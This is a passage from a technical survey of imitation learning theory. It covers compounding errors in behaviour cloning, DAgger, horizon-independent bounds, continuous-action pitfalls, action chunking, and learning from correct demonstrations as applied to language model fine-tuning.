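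## Copying a driver or a robot from recorded demonstrations

When an orbit network predicts many steps ahead, each predicted position becomes an input to the next prediction, so small errors can build up. A machine that learns to drive has the same problem, because every turn of the wheel changes what its camera sees next. According to *An Invitation to Imitation*, the seminal work on learning from demonstrations was Dean Pomerleau's 1989 project on autonomous driving. Pomerleau drove the vehicle himself, recorded the trips, and trained a neural network to predict steering angles from camera images.

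In behaviour cloning, a recorder stores each situation a demonstrator faces together with the action the demonstrator takes, and the learner fits a policy to these pairs by ordinary supervised learning. The learned policy, called the imitator, then acts in the demonstrator's place. The situations are the inputs, the demonstrator's actions are their labels, and the demonstrator's policy is the target rule. In this section, H is the horizon, the number of decisions in one episode, and Π is the hypothesis class, which is now a set of policies.

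The data distribution consists of the situations that arise while the demonstrator is in control, so a PAC guarantee means that the imitator will rarely disagree with the demonstrator in those situations. If the demonstrator always keeps the car within a few centimetres of the middle of the lane, the recordings contain no view from the edge. Two policies that copy the demonstrator in the middle then fit the recordings equally well and have an error rate of zero, even if one steers back from the edge and the other steers off the road.

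The at-least and greater-than rules also differed only on inputs that the learner almost never saw, but the learner had no influence on whether such an input turned up later. An imitator's own errors can lead it to inputs where the rules disagree. A slightly wrong steering angle moves the car away from the middle of the lane, which makes the view less familiar and the next error likely to be larger.

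### What one slip can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's total loss can grow with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. Suppose the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for every step off the road. Let ε be the imitator's error rate in situations the demonstrator encounters, averaged over the H steps.

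Imagine that the demonstrator and the imitator drive identical cars under identical conditions. Until the imitator first disagrees with the demonstrator, both cars are in the same situation. The error rates in the demonstrator's situations therefore limit the chance of a first slip, and adding them up over the H steps gives at most Hε. After the slip, the guarantee no longer applies, and the rest of the episode can cost up to H. On average, then,

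extra cost ≤ Hε × H = H²ε.

With H = 1,000 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.0001, the imitator has about a 10% chance of making a mistake during an episode, which lasts a little over three minutes at five decisions a second. If a mistake ruins the whole episode, the imitator loses 100 steps on average. A classifier with the same error rate would make only 0.1 mistakes on average on 1,000 unrelated inputs. To reduce the worst-case average loss to one step, the imitator would need an error rate of one in a million.

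The imitator spends an average of 100 steps off course only if its mistakes come at the very beginning. Suppose it copies the demonstrator perfectly except at a fork in the road at the first step, where it takes the wrong road 10% of the time and can never turn back. Its average error rate over the 1,000 steps is 0.0001, and it spends an average of 100 steps off course. If every step instead carries the same 0.0001 chance of an irreversible mistake, the average is about 48 steps.

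Errors that can cancel out are almost as expensive. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen about predicting a sequence. The predictor has error rate ε when it receives the correct previous output, but in use it receives its own previous output. Its average number of mistakes over H steps can then be

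H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2,

which is about 47 at these settings. This happens, for instance, if each bit in a sequence depends on the one before, so that after one error the predictor stays wrong until another error puts it right.

### Asking about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and Bagnell proposed two remedies. One trains a separate policy for each step in turn, which is impractical when there are many steps. The other, SMILe, starts with the demonstrator in control and gradually hands control to a random mixture of learned policies. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell later introduced a simpler method, DAgger ("dataset aggregation").

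1. Train a first policy on recorded demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the learner keeps the policy that does best in validation. The learner's questions are membership queries about situations its policy reaches by acting, so it does not have to construct those situations itself.

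Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a human demonstrator and a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. With behaviour cloning, more laps by the demonstrator did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With SMILe, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. Each round used one lap of about 1,000 data points.

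They found the same problem in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right next to one. The behaviour-cloning policy often got stuck there. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the planning program then labelled those situations, and later policies learned to get free.

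How much DAgger can help depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If ε now stands for the imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, then

extra cost ≤ uHε.

To see why, imagine a series of episodes in which the imitator hands over to the demonstrator after 0 steps, after 1 step, and so on up to H. Each episode contains one more action by the imitator than the one before. That action is wrong with probability ε on average, and a wrong action adds at most u to the cost, so the H differences add up to at most uHε. If a wrong turn never sets the demonstrator back more than five steps, the bound for H = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001 is half a step, instead of 100. If a wrong turn can send the car over a cliff, u may be as large as H, and the bound is 100 again.

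DAgger still has to find a policy with a small error rate in its own situations. Each new policy best fits all the situations from earlier rounds. Under a standard condition on the loss function, the average error rate of these policies, each in its own situations, approaches that of the best single policy on all the situations combined. At least one of them must be as good as the average. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to uH. The guarantee is only relative to the best policy in Π, so the error rate may stay high if no policy in Π can handle both the demonstrator's situations and the learner's.

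DAgger also requires a demonstrator who will answer thousands of questions and a learner that can safely make mistakes. A kart in a game can fall off the track without harming anyone, but with a real car it may be better to hand control back to the demonstrator before anything dangerous happens.

### Counting whole demonstrations

The quadratic bound was a standard argument for interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can often avoid the quadratic penalty without asking the demonstrator anything. The H²ε bound is still correct, but the older analysis overestimated how often a well-trained imitator makes mistakes.

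Suppose Π contains a million deterministic policies, including the demonstrator's, and the same policy applies at every step. The horizon is 1,000, and the learner wants an average extra cost of at most 10 steps with 99% confidence. The older analysis treats single steps as the examples. The steps within one demonstration are not independent, so in the worst case n demonstrations provide no more information than n independent steps. The counting argument from the first section then bounds the error rate by

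(ln 1,000,000 + ln 100)/n ≈ 18.4/n.

Multiplying by H² gives 18.4 million/n, so the learner needs about 1.84 million demonstrations.

The same counting argument applies to whole demonstrations, because separate demonstrations are independent. Each demonstration is then one example, and a policy is wrong on it if it disagrees with the demonstrator at any step. With 99% confidence, any policy that reproduces all n demonstrations has at most an 18.4/n chance of disagreeing anywhere in a new one. A disagreement loses at most 1,000 steps, so on average the policy loses at most 18,400/n more steps than the demonstrator. About 1,840 demonstrations are enough to keep that average to 10 steps.

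The older analysis is a thousand times worse because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. After n perfect demonstrations, a policy's error rate per step can still be about 1/n, but only if its wrong actions are concentrated in rare episodes where nearly every action is wrong. The chance that an episode contains any wrong action is then also only about 1/n. That chance can be H times the error rate only if the wrong actions are spread out, with at most one per episode. But then the nH steps recorded in n demonstrations would probably have revealed an error rate of 1/n.

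This calculation assumes that the imitator reproduces every recorded action, which training rarely achieves. Foster and colleagues' main result therefore uses the logarithmic loss, another name for cross-entropy, which charges a policy ln(1/p) for each recorded action, where p is the probability that the policy gave to that action. The sum of the charges over a demonstration depends only on the product of the probabilities, which measures how well the policy accounts for the demonstration as a whole. Let R be the most that an episode can cost. For a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is in Π, with probability at least 1 − δ,

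extra cost ≤ 8R·ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The older bound was of order RH·ln(|Π|/δ)/n. If the learner can lose 1 point at every step, then R = H, and the new bound grows with H instead of H². If only the final result matters, such as whether the car arrives, then R = 1 and the horizon H does not appear in the new bound.

In the example, the new formula requires about 15,300 demonstrations. This is more than 1,840, but the logarithmic loss is much less sensitive to imperfect training. If training stops slightly short of the best possible fit, the effect on the bound can grow with the horizon only through R. With a loss that counts wrong actions, the same shortfall can have H times the effect.

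The proof uses the identical cars again. The chance that the demonstrator and imitator disagree somewhere in an episode is the same whichever is driving, because both face the same situations until they first disagree. The learner can therefore estimate this chance from the demonstrator's recordings, even though the imitator will be driving later.

Avoiding quadratic growth depends on sharing one policy across all steps. If the learner instead chooses a separate policy for each of the 1,000 steps, from a million candidates each time, ln|Π| rises from about 14 to about 13,800 and the quadratic growth returns. DAgger can help in that case if mistakes are recoverable. But most modern systems use the same neural network at every step.

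### What interaction can still add

Foster and colleagues also proved that interactive methods cannot do better in general, even when each wrong action sets the learner back only one step. Suppose one drive in n takes place in fog, and the two policies in Π differ only in fog. There is a good chance that none of the n training drives is foggy, whether the learner watches the demonstrator drive or questions the demonstrator during its own drives. If the learner then guesses the wrong policy, it makes H wrong decisions in every foggy drive, which averages to H/n per drive over all drives.

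An interactive learner can do much better if it can seek out informative situations. Foster and colleagues constructed an example in which the demonstrator never visits one situation where its answer would reveal which policy it follows. Recordings therefore lack that answer, and DAgger doesn't obtain it either, because it asks only about situations that its policies happen to reach. A learner that deliberately goes to the unvisited situation can identify the policy with one question, just as one question about an equal pair identified the at-least rule.

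In another example, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated rule, but its second action can correct any mistake in the first. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while a learner that can ask questions needs to learn only the correction.

### Walking and playing Beamrider

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained imitators on demonstrations by neural networks that they had made deterministic. In Walker2d the network controls the joints of a simulated walking figure, and in Beamrider it plays an Atari game. Each imitator started from new random weights but had the same design as its demonstrator, so the demonstrator's policy was certain to be in Π. The horizon ranged from 50 to 500. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average total was about 1 at every horizon, and the theory therefore predicts that the imitator's shortfall in reward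 will not grow with the horizon.

The results largely agreed. For a given number of demonstrations, the performance gap between the learner and the demonstrator hardly depended on the horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly as the horizon grew in Beamrider. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer demonstrations help because they contain more examples.

They also trained small language models to close sequences of brackets in the right order, and imitation became harder as the horizon grew. This is consistent with the theory, because longer sequences require a more complicated policy and therefore a larger Π. To check this, they measured the size of the demonstrator network's weights, a rough indicator of complexity, and found that it increased with sequence length.

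The guarantees are weaker when their assumptions fail. If the demonstrator makes some choices at random, the number of demonstrations needed for a given performance gap can grow with H² again, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case. The performance gap can also grow with the horizon again when the demonstrator's policy is not in Π.

This may be why DAgger helped so much in the two games. In Super Tux Kart, the imitator was a linear function of an image of only 25 by 19 pixels, so it could hardly reproduce every decision of a human player. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator could use the game's full internal state, while the imitator had only features of the image.

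Language models come closer to meeting the assumptions, because they choose each piece of text from a finite list, use the same network at every step, and are trained with the logarithmic loss. Human writers are not deterministic, though, and many questions have more than one correct answer (see the next section).

### Actions that can be any number

Foster and colleagues' argument requires the imitator to match the demonstrator's actions exactly through most episodes. This is possible when the actions come from a finite list, such as the buttons of a game. But steering angles and the forces on a robot's joints vary continuously, and Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that exact matching is then generally impossible.

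In their example, the target is a function on the numbers from 0 to 1 whose value never changes faster than its input. From n random examples, a learner can predict the function's values to within about 1/n, but in the worst case it has no chance of being exactly right. The cut-off learner in the first section also almost never found the exact value of c, but it usually gave the right label. Here the label is a real number, so the imitator counts as slipping at practically every step. Foster and colleagues' reasoning then shows only that the imitator does at most R worse than the demonstrator, which was true from the start.

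This assumption separates the two sets of results. With continuous actions, a learner can at best come close to the demonstrator at each step, and whether that is good enough depends on how much small errors grow over later steps. Rounding the actions to a finite list would make exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors could grow in the same way.

Simchowitz and colleagues studied exponentially stable systems, where small errors might seem harmless because the effect of any small push fades exponentially fast. They assumed that the system is stable in this way both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. They also assumed that the demonstrator is deterministic, and smooth in the sense that its action changes gradually with the situation.

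Even so, they found a family of such systems in which imitation fails. From n demonstrations, a learner can copy the demonstrator to within a small average error, of order ε_n, in the demonstrator's own situations. But for any method that returns a smooth, deterministic imitator, there is a system in the family where the extra cost is at least of order

1.05^H·ε_n,

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator has to be. At 5% a step, an error grows a millionfold in 284 steps. Collecting enough demonstrations to halve the initial error delays this by only about 14 steps.

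The result applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrations, even if it is also given the cost function. Adding random noise to the imitator's actions does not help if the noise has the same distribution in every situation.

### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. The numbers below come from one choice of the parameter in Simchowitz and colleagues' general formula. The situation is a pair of numbers, x and y, and the action adds u to x and v to y.

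System A: new x = 1.2x + 0.3y + u, new y = −0.3x + 0.6y + v

System B: new x = −0.95x + 0.3y + u, new y = 0.6y + v

Without any action, x and y return to zero in both systems. In system A, x alone would grow by 20% a step, but a positive x pushes y down, and a negative y then pulls x back.

Suppose every demonstration starts with x = 0. The demonstrators in both systems choose u = −0.3y and v = 0, which keeps x at 0 while y shrinks by 40% a step. The recordings from the two systems are therefore identical. If x were not 0, demonstrator A would add −1.2x to u, with a small adjustment to v, while demonstrator B would add 0.95x to u. Each response would bring x back to 0 in one step in its own system.

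An imitator that has learned u = −0.3y must also respond somehow to a nonzero x. Since the imitator is smooth, its response to a small x is close to a fixed multiple, ax. Each step then multiplies x by 1.2 + a in system A and by a − 0.95 in system B. x shrinks in system A only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in system B only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise is a = −0.125, which makes x grow by 7.5% a step in either system.

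In system A, the problem arises partly because the imitator copies the demonstrator correctly. The action −0.3y cancels the effect of y on x, and that effect was keeping the system stable. An imitator that did nothing would be stable in both systems, but it would fail to copy the demonstrator in the recorded situations.

So far x has started at exactly 0, which leaves the imitator no error to magnify. In the full proof, half of the episodes start in a different region, where the demonstrator's first action follows a curved function that brings x to exactly 0. The learner can estimate this function only to within about ε_n, so the imitator's first step leaves a small nonzero x, which then grows.

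A learner can't learn anything about the right response to that error from the demonstrations, however many it has, because the two demonstrators' policies differ only when x is not 0, and x is always 0 in this region of the recordings. The proof depends on the learner not knowing which system it is controlling, since a learner that knew could choose a suitable value of a.

When the system is unstable on its own, the lower bound grows like 2^H, where H is the number of steps, so an error can grow about a millionfold in 20 steps. This bound applies to every imitator, smooth or not, if the system has enough dimensions. The demonstrator's control keeps the system stable, so the demonstrations may show no sign of danger.

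These are worst-case results, and many real systems may be easier. Walker2d also has continuous actions, with six numbers to choose at each step, but Foster and colleagues saw no sign of exponential growth there.

### Imitators that escape the bound

The lower bound for stable systems applies to smooth imitators that respond the same way at every step. An imitator that alternates between two responses can do better. Suppose it uses a = −1.2 at odd steps and a = 0.95 at even steps. In system A, the first step brings x to 0. In system B, the first step multiplies x by −2.15, and the second brings it to 0. The error roughly doubles at worst and then disappears, even though the imitator never identifies the system.

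An imitator can also choose between the two responses by tossing a coin at each step. Each toss has a 50% chance of bringing x to 0, so the chance that x has not reached 0 after ten steps is less than one in a thousand. A run of bad tosses can still produce a large error. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of smooth but randomized imitators, the error either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with additional demonstrations than the error on the demonstrator's situations does.

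Two popular methods in robotics can produce more complicated behaviour of this kind. With action chunking, the imitator commits to several actions in a row before it looks at the situation again. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action through a series of learned steps, so the randomness of its actions can depend on the situation. Researchers usually justify diffusion policies on the grounds that people do the same task in different ways and a policy that averages those ways may fail. Simchowitz and colleagues' results suggest that such policies can help even when the demonstrator always does the same thing.

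Simchowitz and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated system based on their proof. As a policy was trained with ordinary behaviour cloning, its error on held-out demonstrations fell, but it performed worse when it controlled the system. A diffusion policy did better, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. Over long runs, random actions did better than all the learned policies because the system returns to rest by itself. These results come from one artificial system, and the researchers describe the evidence for complex policies as preliminary.

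Better demonstrations can also solve the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors do not grow exponentially under ordinary behaviour cloning if the demonstrator keeps the system stable and visits situations that are sufficiently spread out in all directions. The recordings then include cases where x is not 0, so they show the right response in the situations that the imitator's errors lead to.

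### Chunks and deliberate disturbances

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turned these exceptions into general methods. They proved that for systems that are stable when left alone, action chunking alone keeps the imitator's total error over an episode to at most a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on the horizon.

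Chunking works because the imitator cannot react to its own errors in the middle of a chunk, which gives the system time to reduce them. For example, suppose an error shrinks by 10% at each step within a chunk, but can become five times as large whenever the imitator takes a new observation and starts the next chunk. After 16 steps the error has shrunk by more than a factor of five, so if chunks are at least that long, the error gets smaller from one chunk to the next.

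The imitator has to execute the whole chunk. Predicting several actions but executing only the first gives no such protection, because the imitator still reacts at every step. In a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. Very long chunks add little further benefit and leave the robot unable to respond to anything unexpected. Many robots meet the stability condition because the learned policy only chooses a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there.

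Chunking is not enough when the system is unstable on its own. In the worst case, no other change to the learning method helps either, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add a small random disturbance to each of the demonstrator's actions before it takes effect, but record the intended action. With a car, this would mean nudging the wheel at random while the driver tries to stay in the lane. The recordings then show how the driver corrects small deviations. They prove that this avoids exponential growth if the system and the demonstrator are smooth and the demonstrator keeps the system stable.

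Some demonstrations should remain undisturbed. The disturbances shift the car's average path slightly, so a learner that saw only disturbed drives might never learn exactly what to do on the normal path. Zhang and colleagues prove that in some cases learning only from disturbed drives leaves an error that does not go away, even when a single undisturbed demonstration would have been enough to identify the right policy.

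Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of data collection, and the demonstrator never has to label situations that the learner caused. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it did about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data in several rounds. It was also reliable on a simulated humanoid, where DAgger sometimes did worse because its policies performed too poorly to produce useful situations for the demonstrator to label.

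## Learning to answer from correct answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on questions and expert-written answers. This is behaviour cloning applied to text, in which the model imitates the expert. A mathematics question may have millions of correct answers that differ in method, wording or punctuation. The training data usually contain only one of them, but the model succeeds if it produces any of them.

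Such data depend on two unknown rules. The expert's policy gives the probability of each answer the expert might write, and the correctness rule determines which answers to each question are correct. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared what a learner can achieve when it knows something about the expert's policy with what it can achieve when it knows something about the correctness rule. They treat a whole answer as a single action, so the step-by-step drift described in the previous section does not arise.

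### Two assumptions

Under the demonstrator-class assumption, the expert's policy belongs to a known class Π, and the correctness rule can be anything. The reward-class assumption instead restricts the correctness rule to a known class R and allows any expert policy. R is called a reward class because a correctness rule can be treated as a reward function that gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. In both cases, the learner has to answer new questions correctly almost as often as the expert does.

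If the expert is always right, assuming a small class R of correctness rules is weaker than assuming a small class Π of policies. Each policy in Π defines a rule under which an answer is correct if the policy ever gives it. This produces at most |Π| rules, including one from the expert's own policy. That rule may leave out some correct answers, but it allows only answers the expert might give, all of which are correct. A learner that can handle any small R can therefore handle any small Π.

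A small R does not imply a small Π. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with three correct answers each, and the learner knows the correctness rule, so R has one member. An expert who picks uniformly at random from some nonempty subset of the correct answers has seven possible subsets for each question, which makes 7^1000 possible policies. Sample sizes depend on the natural logarithm of this number, which is about 1,946 and grows with the number of questions. To keep Π small, the learner would have to know a great deal about how this particular expert chooses among correct answers.

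### Where maximum likelihood works and where it fails

Fine-tuning usually minimises the logarithmic loss. This is the same as maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that gives the recorded answers the highest probability. Joshi and colleagues show that it works well when Π is small, by an argument they adapt from Foster and colleagues. For one question, let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the expert and the imitator give answer y. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

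Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))², summed over all answers y.

If the expert never gives a wrong answer, P(y) is 0 for every wrong y, so each wrong answer adds exactly Q(y) to the sum. The distance is therefore at least the probability that the imitator is wrong. With m demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ, maximum likelihood keeps the average of this distance over questions to at most

6·ln(2|Π|/δ)/m.

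For a million policies and ε = δ = 0.01, about 11,500 demonstrations are enough, even if the expert chooses among correct answers at random.

When only R is small, the learner has to decide which policies to fit. One natural choice is every policy that gives only correct answers under some rule in R. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely yes/no questions and two possible rules: a strict rule under which only "yes" is correct, and a lenient rule under which both answers are. The strict rule is true, so the expert always answers "yes". After 100 demonstrations, the learner could fit a policy that answers "yes" to the questions in the sample and "no" to all the others. The lenient rule permits this policy, and no policy has a higher likelihood because it gives every recorded answer probability 1. But it is wrong on at least 99% of the questions. Always answering "yes" has the same likelihood,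 so maximum likelihood does not favor it over the wrong policy.

Another natural choice is one policy for each rule, which picks evenly among the answers that are correct under that rule. Π is then as small as R, but it may not contain the expert's policy. Suppose there is one question and two rules. Under rule 1 the correct answers are P, A, B and C. Under rule 2 they are P, D, E, F and G. Rule 2 is true, and the expert always answers P. After m demonstrations, the likelihoods are

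(1/4)^m for rule 1 and (1/5)^m for rule 2.

Maximum likelihood chooses rule 1 because that rule spreads its probability over fewer answers. The imitator then answers A, B or C three-quarters of the time, and those answers are all wrong. More data strengthen the wrong choice, and 100 demonstrations are nearly five billion times as likely under rule 1 as under rule 2. If rule 1 had 100 correct answers and rule 2 had 101, the imitator would be right 1% of the time.

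Both failures depend on the class of policies. In the last example, maximum likelihood would succeed if the class also included "always answer P". The examples show that a simple correctness rule is not enough to guarantee that fine-tuning works, but they don't show that it fails in practice, because a pretrained language model can represent far more policies than these classes contain.

### A learner that hedges between rules

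Joshi and colleagues also give a learner that works for any finite R. It goes through the demonstrations one at a time and answers each question before it receives the expert's answer. It gets no feedback on whether its own answer was correct.

An obvious method is to keep every rule that fits the demonstrations so far and give the answer that is correct under the most rules. However, this method can learn very slowly. Suppose R has a million rules and each question has two main candidate answers. Answer X is correct under every remaining rule except the true one, and answer Y is correct under every remaining rule except one of the false ones. The two answers are tied, so the learner may pick X, which is wrong. The expert's answer, Y, then eliminates only one rule, so the learner can make this mistake 999,999 times before only the true rule is left.

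Joshi and colleagues avoid this by giving each rule a weight, which starts at 1. For each question, the learner takes three steps.

1. Give the answer for which the rules that count it as correct have the largest total weight.
2. See the expert's answer, and set the weight of every rule under which that answer is wrong to zero.
3. Double the weight of every rule under which the expert's answer is correct and the learner's own answer is wrong.

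In the example, the true rule has weight 2 after the first mistake. This breaks every later tie in favour of Y, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

In general, the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. The learner's answer had at least as much weight as the expert's, so step 3 never adds more weight than step 2 removes, and the total never rises above |R|. The true rule never loses weight, and its weight doubles at every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed |R|. With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

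To answer new questions, the learner keeps the policy it had at each point in its pass through the m demonstrations, and picks one of these policies at random for each question. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most

(16·log₂|R| + 12·log₂(2/δ))/m.

For a million rules and ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is about 41,000 demonstrations. It does not depend on how many correct answers each question has, and it holds however the expert chooses among them. If the learner may give k answers and needs only one to be correct, as when a proof checker can pick out a valid proof, a variant of the algorithm makes at most log_(k+1)|R| mistakes. With nine answers per question and a million rules, it makes at most six mistakes.

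The method is not yet practical for language models. In its simplest form, it stores a weight for every rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If a network with a billion 32-bit parameters computes the correctness rule, log₂|R| can reach 32 billion, and the bound then requires trillions of demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues leave a workable version as an open problem.

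### When the expert makes mistakes

If the expert is sometimes wrong, setting weights to zero could eliminate the true rule. The learner therefore makes smaller adjustments, and the reward can be any score from 0 to 1. Let Δ be the average gap between the expert's score and the best possible score. The learner's score is then below the expert's by at most an amount of order

√(Δ·log|R|/m) + log|R|/m.

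Suppose every question has a correct answer and the expert finds one 95% of the time, so Δ = 0.05. With a million rules, the full bound requires about 2.5 million demonstrations to guarantee that the learner is right at least 94% of the time. When the expert is perfect, it requires 41,000 to guarantee 99%. The guarantee is relative to the expert, so the learner may still make the expert's mistakes. The learner also needs an upper limit on Δ in advance to set the size of its adjustments.

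The argument that a small R is the weaker assumption also fails when the expert is imperfect, because the expert may then give wrong answers. If the expert's habits are simple and the correctness rule is complicated, maximum likelihood may be the better method.

### Succeeding without copying the expert

A learner that succeeds for every small R can't rely on reproducing the expert's distribution of answers, because that is sometimes impossible. In Joshi and colleagues' example, every answer to every question is correct, so a learner gets a perfect score without any demonstrations. Suppose there are 2,000 such yes/no questions, and the expert chose each answer by tossing a coin. By the no-free-lunch argument from the second section, even after 1,000 demonstrations the learner disagrees with the expert on at least a quarter of all questions on average.

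The learner doesn't recover the correctness rule either. Demonstrations include only positive examples, as in Gold's model, and a rule under which every answer is correct fits any number of them. The weights only help the learner find answers that are correct under many of the rules, much as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator could produce valid sentences without identifying the language. Finding the rule would take other evidence, such as the comparisons between answers discussed in the next section.

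The distribution of answers may still matter for some questions, such as those where people disagree. Joshi and colleagues argue that a model should then explain the disagreement in its answer rather than imitate how often people give each opinion.

### All the correct answers, one of them, or a verdict

Joshi and colleagues' bound applies only when R is finite. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies infinite classes in which each question has at most ℓ correct answers. It compares learners that see all the correct answers to each training question, learners that see one correct answer chosen by a demonstrator, and learners that propose an answer and find out only whether it is right.

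One of their examples has three possible answers and two types of target rule. Under a type-A rule, answer 1 is correct for every question, and so is one of 2 and 3, chosen without any pattern from question to question. Under the type-B rule, answers 2 and 3 are correct for every question and 1 never is. A learner that sees all the correct answers to a single question can identify the type, and can then always answer 1 for type A or 2 for type B. A learner that is told whether its answer is correct can identify the type by proposing answer 1 once.

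No number of demonstrations is enough if the demonstrator never gives answer 1. The recorded answers are then an irregular series of 2s and 3s, which fits both types of rule. Suppose the type-B rule has probability 1/3. On an unseen question, answer 1 is then wrong with probability 1/3. Answers 2 and 3 are each wrong half the time under a type-A rule, which has probability 2/3, so each is also wrong with probability 1/3. If there are enough possible questions, nearly every test question is unseen, and the error rate stays close to 1/3.

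To be safe under both types, the learner would have to predict whether the demonstrator will answer 2 or 3. Those answers follow no pattern, so this is as hard as learning when every function is a candidate. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the same obstacle determines whether any class is learnable from demonstrations. Their proof concerns combined rules, each made from up to ℓ + 1 rules in the class. An answer is correct under a combined rule only if it is correct under every rule in the combination. The original class is learnable from demonstrations if and only if the class of combined rules is learnable by someone who sees all the correct answers.

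Even when demonstrations are enough, the learner may need many more of them. Hanneke and colleagues prove this using a grid of questions. Suppose there are 10,000 questions in 100 rows and 100 columns, with possible answers 1 and 2. The demonstrator chose an answer to each question by coin toss, and that answer is always correct. The other answer is also correct, except in one unknown column and one unknown row. In that column, answer 1 is wrong wherever the demonstrator answers 2, and in that row, answer 2 is wrong wherever the demonstrator answers 1.

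The demonstrations contain no information about which row and column these are. On an unseen question, either answer has a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, so a learner that always answers 1 has an average error rate of 0.5% without any data. A learner needs about 6,900 demonstrations to halve that rate, because it has to see half of the questions. A learner that sees all the correct answers to each example question can find the column once it sees a question for which only 2 is correct, and 919 examples give it a 99% chance of seeing one. It can then answer 2 in that column and 1 everywhere else, and will be wrong on at most one question in the grid.

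Suppose the list of possible answers is finite and each question has at most ℓ correct ones. Any class that is learnable from demonstrations can then be learned to error rate ε with order 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. Learners that see all the correct answers to each question need only order 1/ε examples. With up to three correct answers per question, reducing the error rate tenfold can therefore take 1,000 times as many demonstrations, but only about ten times as many examples that show every correct answer. The 1/ε^ℓ rate is the worst case, and other classes need only order 1/ε demonstrations.

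When the number of possible answers is finite, verdicts are enough to learn the same classes as full sets of correct answers. But Hanneke and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to that number, so it is of little use for free text, where the number of possible answers is enormous.

Demonstrations have a further weakness when no rule in the class fits the data exactly. Suppose the correct answers to a question vary, so that two-thirds of the time both 2 and 3 are correct, and otherwise only 1 is. A demonstrator who chooses evenly among the correct answers gives each of the three a third of the time. These frequencies would be the same if 1 swapped places with 2 or 3, so no number of demonstrations can show which answer is correct half as often as the others.

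### Demonstrations that show their steps

Many expert answers include the reasoning behind the result. A language model writes such a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the same network to choose each one. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) compared learners that see all T tokens of a demonstration with learners that see only the last one, the final answer. For learners that see only the answer, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to T for some classes, stays constant for others, and can grow at almost any rate in between. For learners that see every token, it does not have to grow with T.

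Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, showed that when the learner sees the steps, the smallest sufficient number of demonstrations is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, where d measures the complexity of the class of rules for choosing the next token. If there are only two tokens, d is the VC dimension, and for larger vocabularies it is a related dimension. Learning to write a long argument therefore takes no more demonstrations, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict a single token. This holds even though Li counts the whole text as wrong if one token differs from the teacher's. In the previous section, counting whole demonstrations gave a similar result for finite classes, and Li's result also covers infinite ones.

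Li's learner is impractical because, for every new question, it has to consider all the texts that rules in the class could produce. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, found a much simpler learner that applies bagging, described in the first section, to next-token rules. Each rule must reproduce its own resample of the demonstrations exactly, and the rules choose each token by vote. A single rule that fits all the demonstrations may still go wrong somewhere in a long text, and Li showed that this can multiply the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of order log T. Voting helps because, for most questions, only a minority of the rules are wrong at any one step, though the minority may change from step to step. With δ = 0.01, 18 rules are enough for texts of 1,000 tokens and 28 for texts of a million. The method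 achieves the optimal rate for a vocabulary of two tokens, and comes within a factor of the logarithm of the vocabulary size for larger ones.

All three papers assume that each question has exactly one correct text. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran acknowledge that this is unrealistic for tasks such as proving a theorem. Joshi and colleagues' learner allows many correct proofs, since it can treat a whole proof as one answer, but its guarantee covers only finite classes of correctness rules.

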